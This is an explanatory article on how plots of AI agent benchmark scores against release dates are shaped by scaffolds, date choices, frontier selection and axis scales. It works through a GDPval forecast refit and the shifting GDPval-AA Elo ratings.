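# AI agent scores on professional benchmarks plotted against model release dates

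## What a plot of scores against release dates measures

A professional benchmark is a fixed set of tasks taken from or modelled on paid expert work, with a rule for scoring the results. A task might be a freelance animation job, a valuation spreadsheet, a contract to review or a bug to fix in a large program. Research groups and AI companies give these tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or office software. They often plot each agent's score against its model's release date. Newer models tend to score higher, and readers take the slope of the plot for the pace of AI progress.

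How steep the trend looks depends partly on the software around each model, which event counts as its release, which models are used to draw the line, and the scale on the vertical axis. These decisions are hard to see in the finished plot.

### What one dot stands for

A language model only takes in and produces text, so to fill in a spreadsheet it needs software that passes it the instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops the run. This software is called a scaffold or harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h. It divides the harness into three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and one ends the run. Each dot on a plot is the score of a model and harness together, though its label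 usually names only the model.

Published figures for the effect of h range from almost nothing to tens of points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standardised scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, with a deliberately simple scaffold. The same model had reached 62.2% with the best public scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers a broader range of realistic work tasks, found that the share of general tasks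 GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 points across scaffolds.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) suggests that the choice of scaffold often makes little difference. The study ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run unchanged. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. There were exceptions. With one model, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them.

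These results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Han compared mature products as shipped, while Pimpale and colleagues reported the gap between a bare-bones scaffold and the top of a public leaderboard, where scaffolds often come with extra computation and prompts written for that benchmark. Many of the large published gaps also rest on single runs, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores of ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A difference of a few points between two dots on the plot may therefore be noise, and the gain from replacing a plain scaffold with a tuned one can look like the improvement from a new generation of models.

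A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort, which controls how much computation it uses on a task, and on its budget, which caps the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps or hours it may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on its main benchmarks, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. Scores rose substantially on several of these benchmarks, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, where they solved tasks that had been out of reach. A low fixed budget therefore tends to flatten a trend line. Raising the budget with each new model makes the line too steep, because it then reflects larger budgets as well as better models.

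The score also depends on the grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a panel of professionals or a second language model. If it is a language model, the choice of model can have a sizeable effect on the score, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Infrastructure errors can also lower scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computing cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of such errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

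As a result, a plot can show several scores for one model at a single release date. One Epoch AI data set lists four scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They range from 67% to 79%, and all are dated 22 May 2025. For an earlier Claude model, Anthropic reported 65% on the same questions, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the difference to settings.

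Epoch AI explains that an evaluator can defensibly choose either of two setups. Running every model in one standard scaffold makes the models comparable, while running each model in the best product available comes closer to showing what the technology can do at that moment. If an evaluator switches from the first setup to the second partway along the time axis, the line combines gains from better scaffolds with gains from better models.

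### Which date goes on the horizontal axis

The release date is the day a model became available to outside users. Pimpale and colleagues use the date of official release to the public. They acknowledge that the date is useful for prediction only as a stand-in for better algorithms and larger training runs, which developers of leading models mostly no longer disclose.

"Available" can refer to several dates. A developer may finish training a model in January, announce it in March, let selected partners try a preview in April and open it to everyone in July. The choice among these dates changes the slope of the line when the delays differ between models. If every model had the same delays, it would only shift the whole line sideways. For example, if two models opened to the public in January and July with scores 20 points apart, the slope is 3.3 points a month. Dating the later model by its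 April preview, while keeping the January date for the earlier one, raises the slope to 6.7 points a month.

Data sets mix these events. Epoch AI's database of AI models has a single field for "the publication, announcement, or release date", and Epoch AI enters 1 July where only the year is known. McFadyen and colleagues list Anthropic's Mythos Preview under April 2026, although they tested a newer version than the one in their institute's initial evaluation. The date training ended rarely becomes public. One exception concerns the unreleased Anthropic models in an investigation, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported had finished training between July and October 2026.

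A trend line through "all models" covers only the models that someone chose to test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the list there is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI prioritises leading releases from the main laboratories in its own testing.

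### The best model and the typical model

A frontier release is a model that scored higher on a benchmark than every model released before it. The frontier line is the line fitted through those releases, or joining them, with everything else left out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this selection as the default in earlier analyses by both Epoch and METR. (The word has a second life in Epoch's model database, where a "frontier model" is one of the top five by training computation, whatever its scores.)

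Leaving models out sounds like cherry-picking. Whether it is depends on what the reader wants to know, and an invented data set makes the difference plain. Suppose eight models come out within a year:

| Month | Model | Score | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10% | yes |
| 4 | B | 20% | yes |
| 6 | C | 12% | no |
| 8 | D | 30% | yes |
| 9 | E | 14% | no |
| 10 | F | 15% | no |
| 11 | G | 16% | no |
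| 12 | H | 40% | yes |

Models C, E, F and G are small and cheap, and their developers did not intend them to set records. The frontier line through A, B, D and H rises by 2.5 points a month and reaches 40% in month 12. An ordinary least-squares line through all eight models rises by 1.3 points a month and reaches about 26%. Removing the four cheap models raises the least-squares line to match the frontier line, although the best score available in each month stays the same.

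A company that can buy any model on the market and wants to know what work it could hand over to an agent needs the frontier line. Pimpale and colleagues choose that line for this reason, and because they expect new risks to appear first in the strongest models. Someone who wants to know how good the next release is likely to be, without knowing its developer or price, needs the line through all models. That line also depends on which kinds of models companies choose to release, so a year with many cheap releases pulls it down.

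One weakness of the frontier line is that it cannot fall, because models that score below the record are left out. When identical runs differ by several points, the line also favours models that had a lucky run. It usually contains few points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) assembled scores for 39 models over almost seven years, but had only 7 to 10 frontier points for each of the five benchmarks on which it fitted growth curves. Professional benchmarks are newer, and some published trends rest on only three points. The frequency of releases can also distort the line, so Epoch AI repeats its fits on data with one interpolated value per day.

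*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that 98% of models of a given size and release date stay below. A single record score therefore doesn't determine the result, but the method needs scores from far more models than most professional benchmarks have.

### Points, log-odds and doubling times

The vertical axis usually shows a percentage, which compresses differences near 0 and 100. A common remedy is to convert the success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A rise from 2.5% to 5% roughly doubles the odds of success, from 1/39 to 1/19, and raises the log-odds by about 0.72. A rise from 50% to 52.5% increases the odds only from 1 to about 1.11 and the log-odds by about 0.10. The two gains look equal on a percentage axis, but on a log-odds axis the first looks about seven times as large as the second.

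A doubling time describes growth differently again, as the time in which a quantity doubles if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. With a score y₁ at the start and y₂ after a time T,

doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln(y₂/y₁).

The fraction ln(y₂/y₁)/ln 2 counts how many doublings have taken place, and the formula divides the elapsed time by that count. Applied to the frontier releases in the invented data, the three measures give this:

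| Interval | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 4 | 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 | 4.0 months |
| Months 4 to 8 | 20% to 30% | 10 | 0.54 | 6.8 months |
| Months 8 to 12 | 30% to 40% | 10 | 0.44 | 9.6 months |

Progress was perfectly steady, or it slowed by nearly half, or the doubling time more than doubled. All three descriptions are correct.

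Doubling times are also sensitive to small changes in the first score when that score is very low. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a score of 2.5% is five successes. If the score rises from 2.5% to 10% in a year, the doubling time is 6 months. If the early agent had completed two more tasks, the doubling time would be 7.9 months.

A percentage also cannot keep doubling. Over the invented year, the frontier score rose from 10% to 40%, a doubling time of 6 months. At that rate, it would pass 100% before month 20. A measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task an agent can complete, does not have this problem. For percentages, Pimpale and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the maximum. The curve becomes a straight line when the scores are plotted as log-odds. The straight line is convenient, but it does not make log-odds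 the true scale of ability. On that scale, the step from 2.5% to 5% equals the step from 95% to 97.5%, and nobody has established that the two take the same improvement in skill.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are also indistinguishable but score well below the maximum, perhaps because the test is noisy or current models share a weakness. The paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with its statistical uncertainty on 60 text benchmarks, and finds high or very high saturation on 29. Its rule applies the label readily, since it treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20 and can also count a tight cluster of low scores as saturation.

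The maximum achievable score can be below 100%, because faulty tasks can reject correct work. Estimates of this maximum from the plotted scores are unreliable. When Krakauer fitted growth curves to frontier scores, he got maximums of 94% and 92% for two benchmarks and an impossible 104% for a third.

### Three claims from one plot

People use the same plot to support three claims that need quite different evidence.

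At minimum, a plot of scores against release dates describes past performance. It shows how agents built on models from a given period scored on the benchmark's tasks under the test conditions. This description holds if the scores are accurate and the evaluator either kept the conditions comparable or reported where they changed.

A forecast also assumes that whatever raised the scores will keep raising them along a particular curve. Forecasters can test their method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Pimpale and colleagues did this for frontier scores on a set of question-answering benchmarks. Their typical error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates, and 8 to 10 points when they first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict scores. Their forecasts for agents, made in February 2025, depended heavily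 on the scaffold. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified using results from their simple scaffold, and 87% when they added the best public results.

The most ambitious claim, that an agent scoring 40% can do 40% of a profession's tasks or will soon replace the people who do them, requires evidence beyond the plot. The benchmark's tasks must resemble the job's in both their mix and their messiness. METR explains why an agent that can handle eight-hour tasks in its tests could not automate all jobs. The test tasks come mainly from software, they suit a newcomer with little background knowledge, and an algorithm can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when evaluators judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic scoring.

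In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that agents perform far worse on real work than popular extrapolations project. If he is right, both the claim about work and those forecasts are wrong, but the past scores don't change.

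## GDPval: a forecast drawn from three releases

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark in which models produce professional work such as legal briefs, revenue forecasts and nursing care plans, and professionals judge whether it is as good as a colleague's. Soon afterwards an online forecaster drew a line through three of the scores and extended it. The forecaster predicted that experts would prefer the AI's work 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% of the time by late 2027. Mid-2026 has passed, so we can now check the first prediction.

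### How the scores come about

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The occupations were chosen for their large total wage bills and because they consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from these. Experts estimated that the median public task takes five hours and the longest takes 100.

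Graders are professionals from the same occupation who receive the request and reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. The headline score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work to be as good as or better than the human professional's. Each model made three attempts at every task and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

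The comparison is only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes have guessed who produced a deliverable, since OpenAI's models often use em dashes, Claude tends to write in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Two experts grading the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and less often when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore recommend human graders.

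GDPval was only partly a test of agents. OpenAI's models had web search and a code interpreter, with libraries for making documents, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's chat interface to include its file-creation feature. A model could therefore work in several steps, writing code, producing a file, looking at the result and fixing it. GPT-5 inspected its own pages as images in only 15% of runs until the researchers added a prompt telling it to check its layouts. That share then rose to 97%, and the prompting raised its win rate by 5 points. Models got everything they needed at the outset and submitted once, so they could not ask the client a question or revise a draft after feedback.

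Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6% wins or ties. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort reached 38.8%, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 34.1%. The paper reports that the scores of OpenAI's leading models rose "roughly linearly over time". OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), calls the trend clear and linear.

That trend starts with GPT-4o, from May 2024, whose score is slightly uncertain. The paper's table of cost savings gives 12.5%, but Tejal Patwardhan, who leads evaluations at OpenAI, gave 13.7% in an interview that appears in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5's score is 3.1 times the lower figure but 2.8 times the higher one. OpenAI wrote that performance "more than doubled" in the text of its announcement and "more than tripled" in a caption.

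### Refitting the line

The forecaster used a log-odds axis and kept only the models that set a record when they were released. Three of the seven models in the paper did: GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, o3 on 16 April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025. The forecaster excluded GPT-5 because it came out two days after Opus 4.1 and scored lower.

With scores of 12.5%, 34.1% and 47.6%, ordinary least squares gives

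ln(p/(1−p)) = −0.145 + 0.123 · m,

where p is the win-or-tie rate and m is the number of months since 5 August 2025. (The paper defines the rate in its cost table as wins alone. But the table has GPT-5 at 39.0%, almost exactly its win-or-tie score, so the 12.5% for GPT-4o probably includes ties as well.) The line passes within 1.5 points of all three scores. It crosses 50% in September 2025, 75% in early June 2026 and 95% in early September 2027, which reproduces the published forecast closely.

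Dropping one point at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Points used | Slope, log-odds per month | Reaches 75% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.123 | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| Without GPT-4o | 0.154 | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| Without o3 | 0.125 | May 2026 | August 2027 |
| Without Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.116 | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| GPT-5 in place of Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.104 | October 2026 | April 2028 |

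The last row shows the fairest way to remove Opus 4.1. If OpenAI had tested only its own models, GPT-5 would have been the third record-holder, and the date for 75% would have moved back four months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one Anthropic model, the only one of the three that ran in a different scaffold.

The choice of axis matters about as much. A straight line through the same three scores in percentage points, which is closer to what OpenAI meant by a linear trend, rises by 2.3 points a month. It doesn't reach 75% until September 2026, but it then overtakes the log-odds line, reaching 95% in May 2027 and passing 100% a few months later.

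### Three points, two parameters

The fitted line has an R-squared of 0.996, meaning that it accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the scores. With only three points, this is close to worthless, as the forecaster warned, although it would be impressive in most settings.

Three rising scores usually lie close to a straight line, even if they are random. If we draw three numbers from a normal distribution and assign them to the three release dates in rising order, as they must be if each release is to set a record, the R-squared will be above 0.9 more than half the time and above 0.996 about one time in eight.

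The standard calculation of uncertainty gives the same conclusion. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, so fitting one to three points leaves one degree of freedom. The only evidence of how noisy the scores are is then the amount by which the three points fail to line up. Statisticians allow for such a poor estimate by widening the interval. A 95% interval on the slope extends 12.7 standard errors either side with one degree of freedom, compared with about 2 when there is plenty of data.

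The standard error of the monthly rate is 0.0076 log-odds, so its 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.220. Starting from Opus 4.1's score, scores would reach 75% in January 2026 at the fastest rate in that interval and in spring 2029 at the slowest. The fitted line gives 75% for a new frontier release in early June 2026, with a 95% range of 29% to 96%.

Even that range is unreliable, because a small change in one score can alter it substantially. The cost table lists o3 at 35.2% instead of 34.1%. Using that value changes the slope by less than 1% but shrinks its interval by almost half, because the three points happen to fall closer to a straight line. The narrower interval reflects no new information about the pace of AI progress. The analysis also assumes that a straight line in log-odds is the right shape, and three points are too few to test that.

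### What OpenAI reported next

OpenAI published new scores with its next few models. Here they are beside the value of the three-point line on each release date:

| Model | Release | Line | Wins or ties | Wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 December 2025 | 59% | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 67% | 83.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 71% | 84.9% | not given |

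If ties count, the forecast of 75% by mid-2026 came true with about three months to spare. OpenAI wasn't the only company to get there, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 67.3%.)

But the forecast was that experts would *prefer* the AI's work, which excludes ties. Counting ties as preferences is a common mistake. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also describes Opus 4.1's 47% as the share of cases in which raters preferred its work. On wins alone, GPT-5.4 scored 70.8% in March, still short of 75%. That figure comes from a chart caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*, and it deserves some caution because the same caption puts ties at an impossible 69.2%. Subtracting wins from the combined total of wins and ties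 leaves 12.2%. OpenAI gave no wins-only figure for GPT-5.5, so the forecast for mid-2026, taken literally, is undecided.

Ties also account for much of the largest jump in the series. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 70.9% for the new model and 38.8% for GPT-5, a gain of 32 points in four months. Clear wins rose by only 14 points, from 35.5% to 49.8%. The rest came from ties, which rose from about 3% of comparisons to 21%. OpenAI does not explain the increase in ties. GPT-5.2's work may have been so close to the professionals' that graders couldn't choose, or the graders may have had different instructions or been different people. A third version of the score, labelled "no ties", rose by 24 points.

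The test conditions also changed. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and it ran GPT-5.2 at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting in ChatGPT's Pro plan. GPT-5's 38.8% is still the September score, so the difference between the two scores reflects better tools as well as a better model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, GPT-5.4 ran at a slightly higher effort setting than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released between the two, scored 70.9%, the same as GPT-5.2.

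It is clear who did the grading only for the early scores. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result to expert human judges. *GDPval* (2026), a conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes blinded expert comparisons and reports a top score of roughly 74% wins plus ties. That matches the 74.1% of GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that uses more computation. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI does not say who or what graded the work. This matters because the automated grader was least reliable on this kind of model.

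By spring the scores had also begun to get closer together. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points. If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, the standard error of a score at that level could be as much as 2.5 points. The Pro versions of both models scored slightly below the standard ones, at 82.0% and 82.3%, which would be odd if the test could still measure small differences in ability.

After that the series seems to stop. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, replaces the win-or-tie rate with a rating from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another on the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its next generation, has no GDPval score. Unless OpenAI reports win-or-tie rates again, nobody will be able to check the forecast of a 95% win-or-tie rate by late 2027.

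### A good forecast or a lucky one

The forecast correctly predicted that scores would keep rising above GPT-5's 38.8%, as they did within months of autumn 2025. The log-odds axis was also the better choice. The log-odds line was 12, 16 and 14 points too low for the three models in the table, while a straight line in percentage points would have been 16, 22 and 20 points too low.

Those misses are still large, about the size of the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts from release dates, and they are all in the same direction. GPT-5.5 reached in April the score that the line predicted for November. The forecast still came true because it was worded as "by mid-2026", and a forecast of that form comes true whenever progress is faster than predicted. Four of the five lines in the table of refits would have passed the same test or missed it by a few weeks.

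The three later scores are not separate tests of the forecast, because they all come from OpenAI, which designed the benchmark, chose the settings and knew which skills it rewarded. In its announcement of GDPval, OpenAI had already described training an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its score would go up, and it did. With GPT-5.4, the company put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which are much of what GDPval's graders look at. That focus may be useful to customers, but a line through three older scores can't predict a developer's decision to work on a benchmark's subject matter.

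So the forecast's success is weak evidence for the method. A range that reflected the uncertainty would have been wide enough to also include a frontier score of 35% in June 2026. Stronger evidence would be forecasts on many benchmarks, each with a stated range, where the outcomes fell within those ranges about as often as predicted.

### From tasks to jobs

The forecaster also suggested that most of current US GDP could be automated as early as 2027. No GDPval score could support that, because workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP, and the test leaves out their physical work. Even within office work, the public tasks touch only 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O\*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve.

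The paper lists other omissions: knowledge that people carry in their heads, proprietary software, and communication with colleagues or clients. Every prompt gives the full context, whereas in a real job, finding out what needs doing is often a large part of the work. In one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find a number or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer.

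Then there is the cost of checking. On the paper's estimates an average public task takes a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing the AI's version takes 109. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals. But suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough. Writing w for the win rate, the expected time in minutes is

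model time + 109 + (1 − w) · 404.

For GPT-5, the 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the same formula gives about 2.3-fold. Even a perfect score would give only 3.6-fold, because a person still spends 109 minutes reviewing the work. If reviewers learn to trust the model and check less, the speed-up grows, but so does the damage from its mistakes. Experts who re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic. The win-or-tie rate counts a report that would get someone hurt as one loss, the same as a report that is slightly dull.

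Some people who know the work doubt the scores. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Adam Karvonen, who had provided manufacturing tasks for GDPval. Claude Opus scored 47% in that field, near parity with professionals, but Karvonen thought it was "completely awful" at those tasks. One person's judgement of a handful of tasks can't overturn an average over 1,980 comparisons, but the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so disagreement like his is not surprising.

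Windfall Trust makes the wider objection by comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects with much looser instructions. Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons, but the agents tested on the freelance projects that same autumn successfully completed at most about 2.5% of them.

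## GDPval-AA: ratings that depend on the other models

The rating that OpenAI adopted in July 2026 comes from GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis built on GDPval's 220 public tasks. In the current version, two AI models do the same task, a third picks the better result, and a statistical fit turns many such verdicts into one rating per model. Human professionals neither compete nor judge. This makes the process cheap enough to repeat with every release. A July copy of the leaderboard in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* has over 300 entries, counting each effort setting separately, while OpenAI's series has only a handful. The drawback is that an unchanged model's rating can move by a hundred points.

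### From deliverables to ratings

Every model works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own open-source scaffold. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent gets a Linux sandbox containing the task's reference files. It can run shell commands, search the web, fetch pages, view images, submit its files or abandon the task. It has 250 turns, each consisting of one message from the model and any tool calls in it. If the conversation fills more than 70% of the model's context window, Stirrup prompts the model for a summary and clears the earlier turns. Each model attempts each task once and, as in GDPval, can't ask the client questions. The common scaffold makes models easier to compare than in OpenAI's series, though some may do better in their developers' own products.

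Language models do all the judging. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, always using Gemini for tasks with audio or video. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two submissions, labelled A and B at random. Documents are provided as both text and page images, so that layout can be assessed. Early comparisons test each model on a range of tasks, with different judges and opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a comparison with an obvious winner adds little information.

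Rotating the judges limits the effect of any one judge favouring its own company's models, but it doesn't correct for biases that all three share, such as a possible preference for longer reports or neater slides. Opus 5 also now judges models that rank well above it, including its own successor. It is unclear whether it can still distinguish good work from very good work at that level. One reason for doubt is that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts less often on OpenAI's stronger models.

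The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected score against that model is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the leaderboard as it stood in November 2026, Claude Opus 5 (released in July) has 1730 and Claude Opus 5.5 (September) has 1866. The difference is 136 points, so

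E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.34)) = 1/(1 + 0.457) ≈ 0.69.

The newer model should win about 69% of comparisons, or somewhere between 65% and 72% after allowing for the uncertainty in both ratings.

An Elo axis has no upper limit because it is a log-odds axis, rescaled so that one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points.

The 69% may overstate how often Opus 5.5 beats Opus 5 in the actual comparisons, because Artificial Analysis now fits its ratings with Crowd-BT, a method that allows for mistakes by the judges. In its standard form, a judge of quality q picks the higher-rated model with probability qE + (1 − q)(1 − E), where E is the win probability implied by the ratings. If q were 0.9 (an invented value), Opus 5.5 would win only 65% of the comparisons, and the shortfall would be attributed to judging error. Plain Elo would turn the same 65% into a gap of 107 points instead of 136. Switching from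 Elo to Crowd-BT could therefore make a trend line about a quarter steeper with no new evidence about the models.

### The November ratings by release date

Here are some of the top 15 entries, in order of release month:

| Model and effort setting | Release (2026) | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | July | 1730 | ±18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September | 1767 | ±18 |
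| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | September | 1741 | ±18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | September | 1866 | ±26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | September | 1836 | ±22 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | October | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | November | 1830 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | November | 1753 | ±24 |

The frontier line climbs 136 points from July to September and then stays flat, because no model released in October or November beat Opus 5.5. The average gain from July is therefore 68 points a month if the plot ends in September, but 34 if it ends in November.

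Opus 5.5's 36-point lead over Fable 5.2 is too uncertain to show that progress paused. The 95% uncertainty on the difference is about 37 points if the two errors are independent, so the models could be equally good. Even if the lead is real, 36 points means that Opus 5.5 wins 55% of the time. The top three models are within 10 points of each other.

Averaging by release month doesn't help much either, because the list includes only the 15 highest entries, and its cutoff at 1730 hides most of any change in the typical release. The September releases on it average 1798, the October ones 1792 and the November ones 1797. The list contains no OpenAI model, so either the company's latest ones scored below 1730 or Artificial Analysis had not rated them.

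### How effort moves the dot

Fable 5.2 scores 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at xhigh, the next setting down. That 77-point gap is larger than the 63-point gain at maximum effort over Fable 5.1, which came out two months earlier. At xhigh, the two models differ by only 12 points, well within the uncertainty. Whether a plot shows clear progress between the two releases therefore depends on which effort setting it uses.

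A fixed correction would not solve this, because the gap between the two settings varies by model. It is 26 points for Fable 5.1, 30 for Opus 5.5 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The gap is much larger across the full range of settings. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Opus 5's ratings spanned 407 points from low to maximum effort, with about eight times as many output tokens at maximum effort. Under the Elo formula, Opus 5 at maximum effort would beat Opus 5 at low effort 91% of the time.

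Some of the gains between releases have come with extra computation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 used 30–60% more tokens than Opus 4.5, and in June that Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum effort took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on this kind of work. But extra computation doesn't explain all the gains. According to figures collected by systems-analysis.ru, Claude Opus 4.8 rated 137 points above Opus 4.7 while using 35% fewer output tokens per task.

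A dot can reflect the work of two models. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a query, a second model handles it. In the tests that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes, Opus 4.8 took over on 2% of tasks. That is only four or five of the 220 tasks, too few to affect the rating much.

### Three versions in one year

The first version appeared in January 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge and a limit of 100 turns. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2, which set human performance at 1000, replaced the single judge with a rotating panel and raised the limit to 250 turns. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons and re-anchored the scale but kept the name version 2. Version 2.1 followed that autumn. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (maximum effort) at 1600 and uses the Crowd-BT fit. Artificial Analysis says this last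 change shifted the scores but largely preserved the order.

These are the ratings of four models through the changes:

| Model | Version 1, early June | Version 2, mid-June | Version 2, 24 July | Version 2.1, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 1818 | 1747 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1638 | | |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1769 | 1531 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 1861 | 1730 |

Fable 5 had three ratings in under seven weeks. Its July rating of 1747 is calculated from Opus 5's launch rating of 1861, which Artificial Analysis put 114 points above Fable 5. By November, Opus 5 had fallen 131 points. The September re-anchoring, version 2.1 and new opponents may all have contributed, but the published ratings don't show how much each did.

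Moving the anchor alone would have shifted every model by the same amount, but in version 2 Fable 5 lost 114 points and Opus 4.8 lost 252. On version 1, Fable 5 was 42 points ahead of Opus 4.8, which scored 1890 on the archived June leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. With that lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win 56% of their comparisons. A week later, on version 2, it was 180 points ahead, which raised its expected win rate to 74%. The new judges, the longer turn limit or both changed the result, and the slope between the two releases more than quadrupled.

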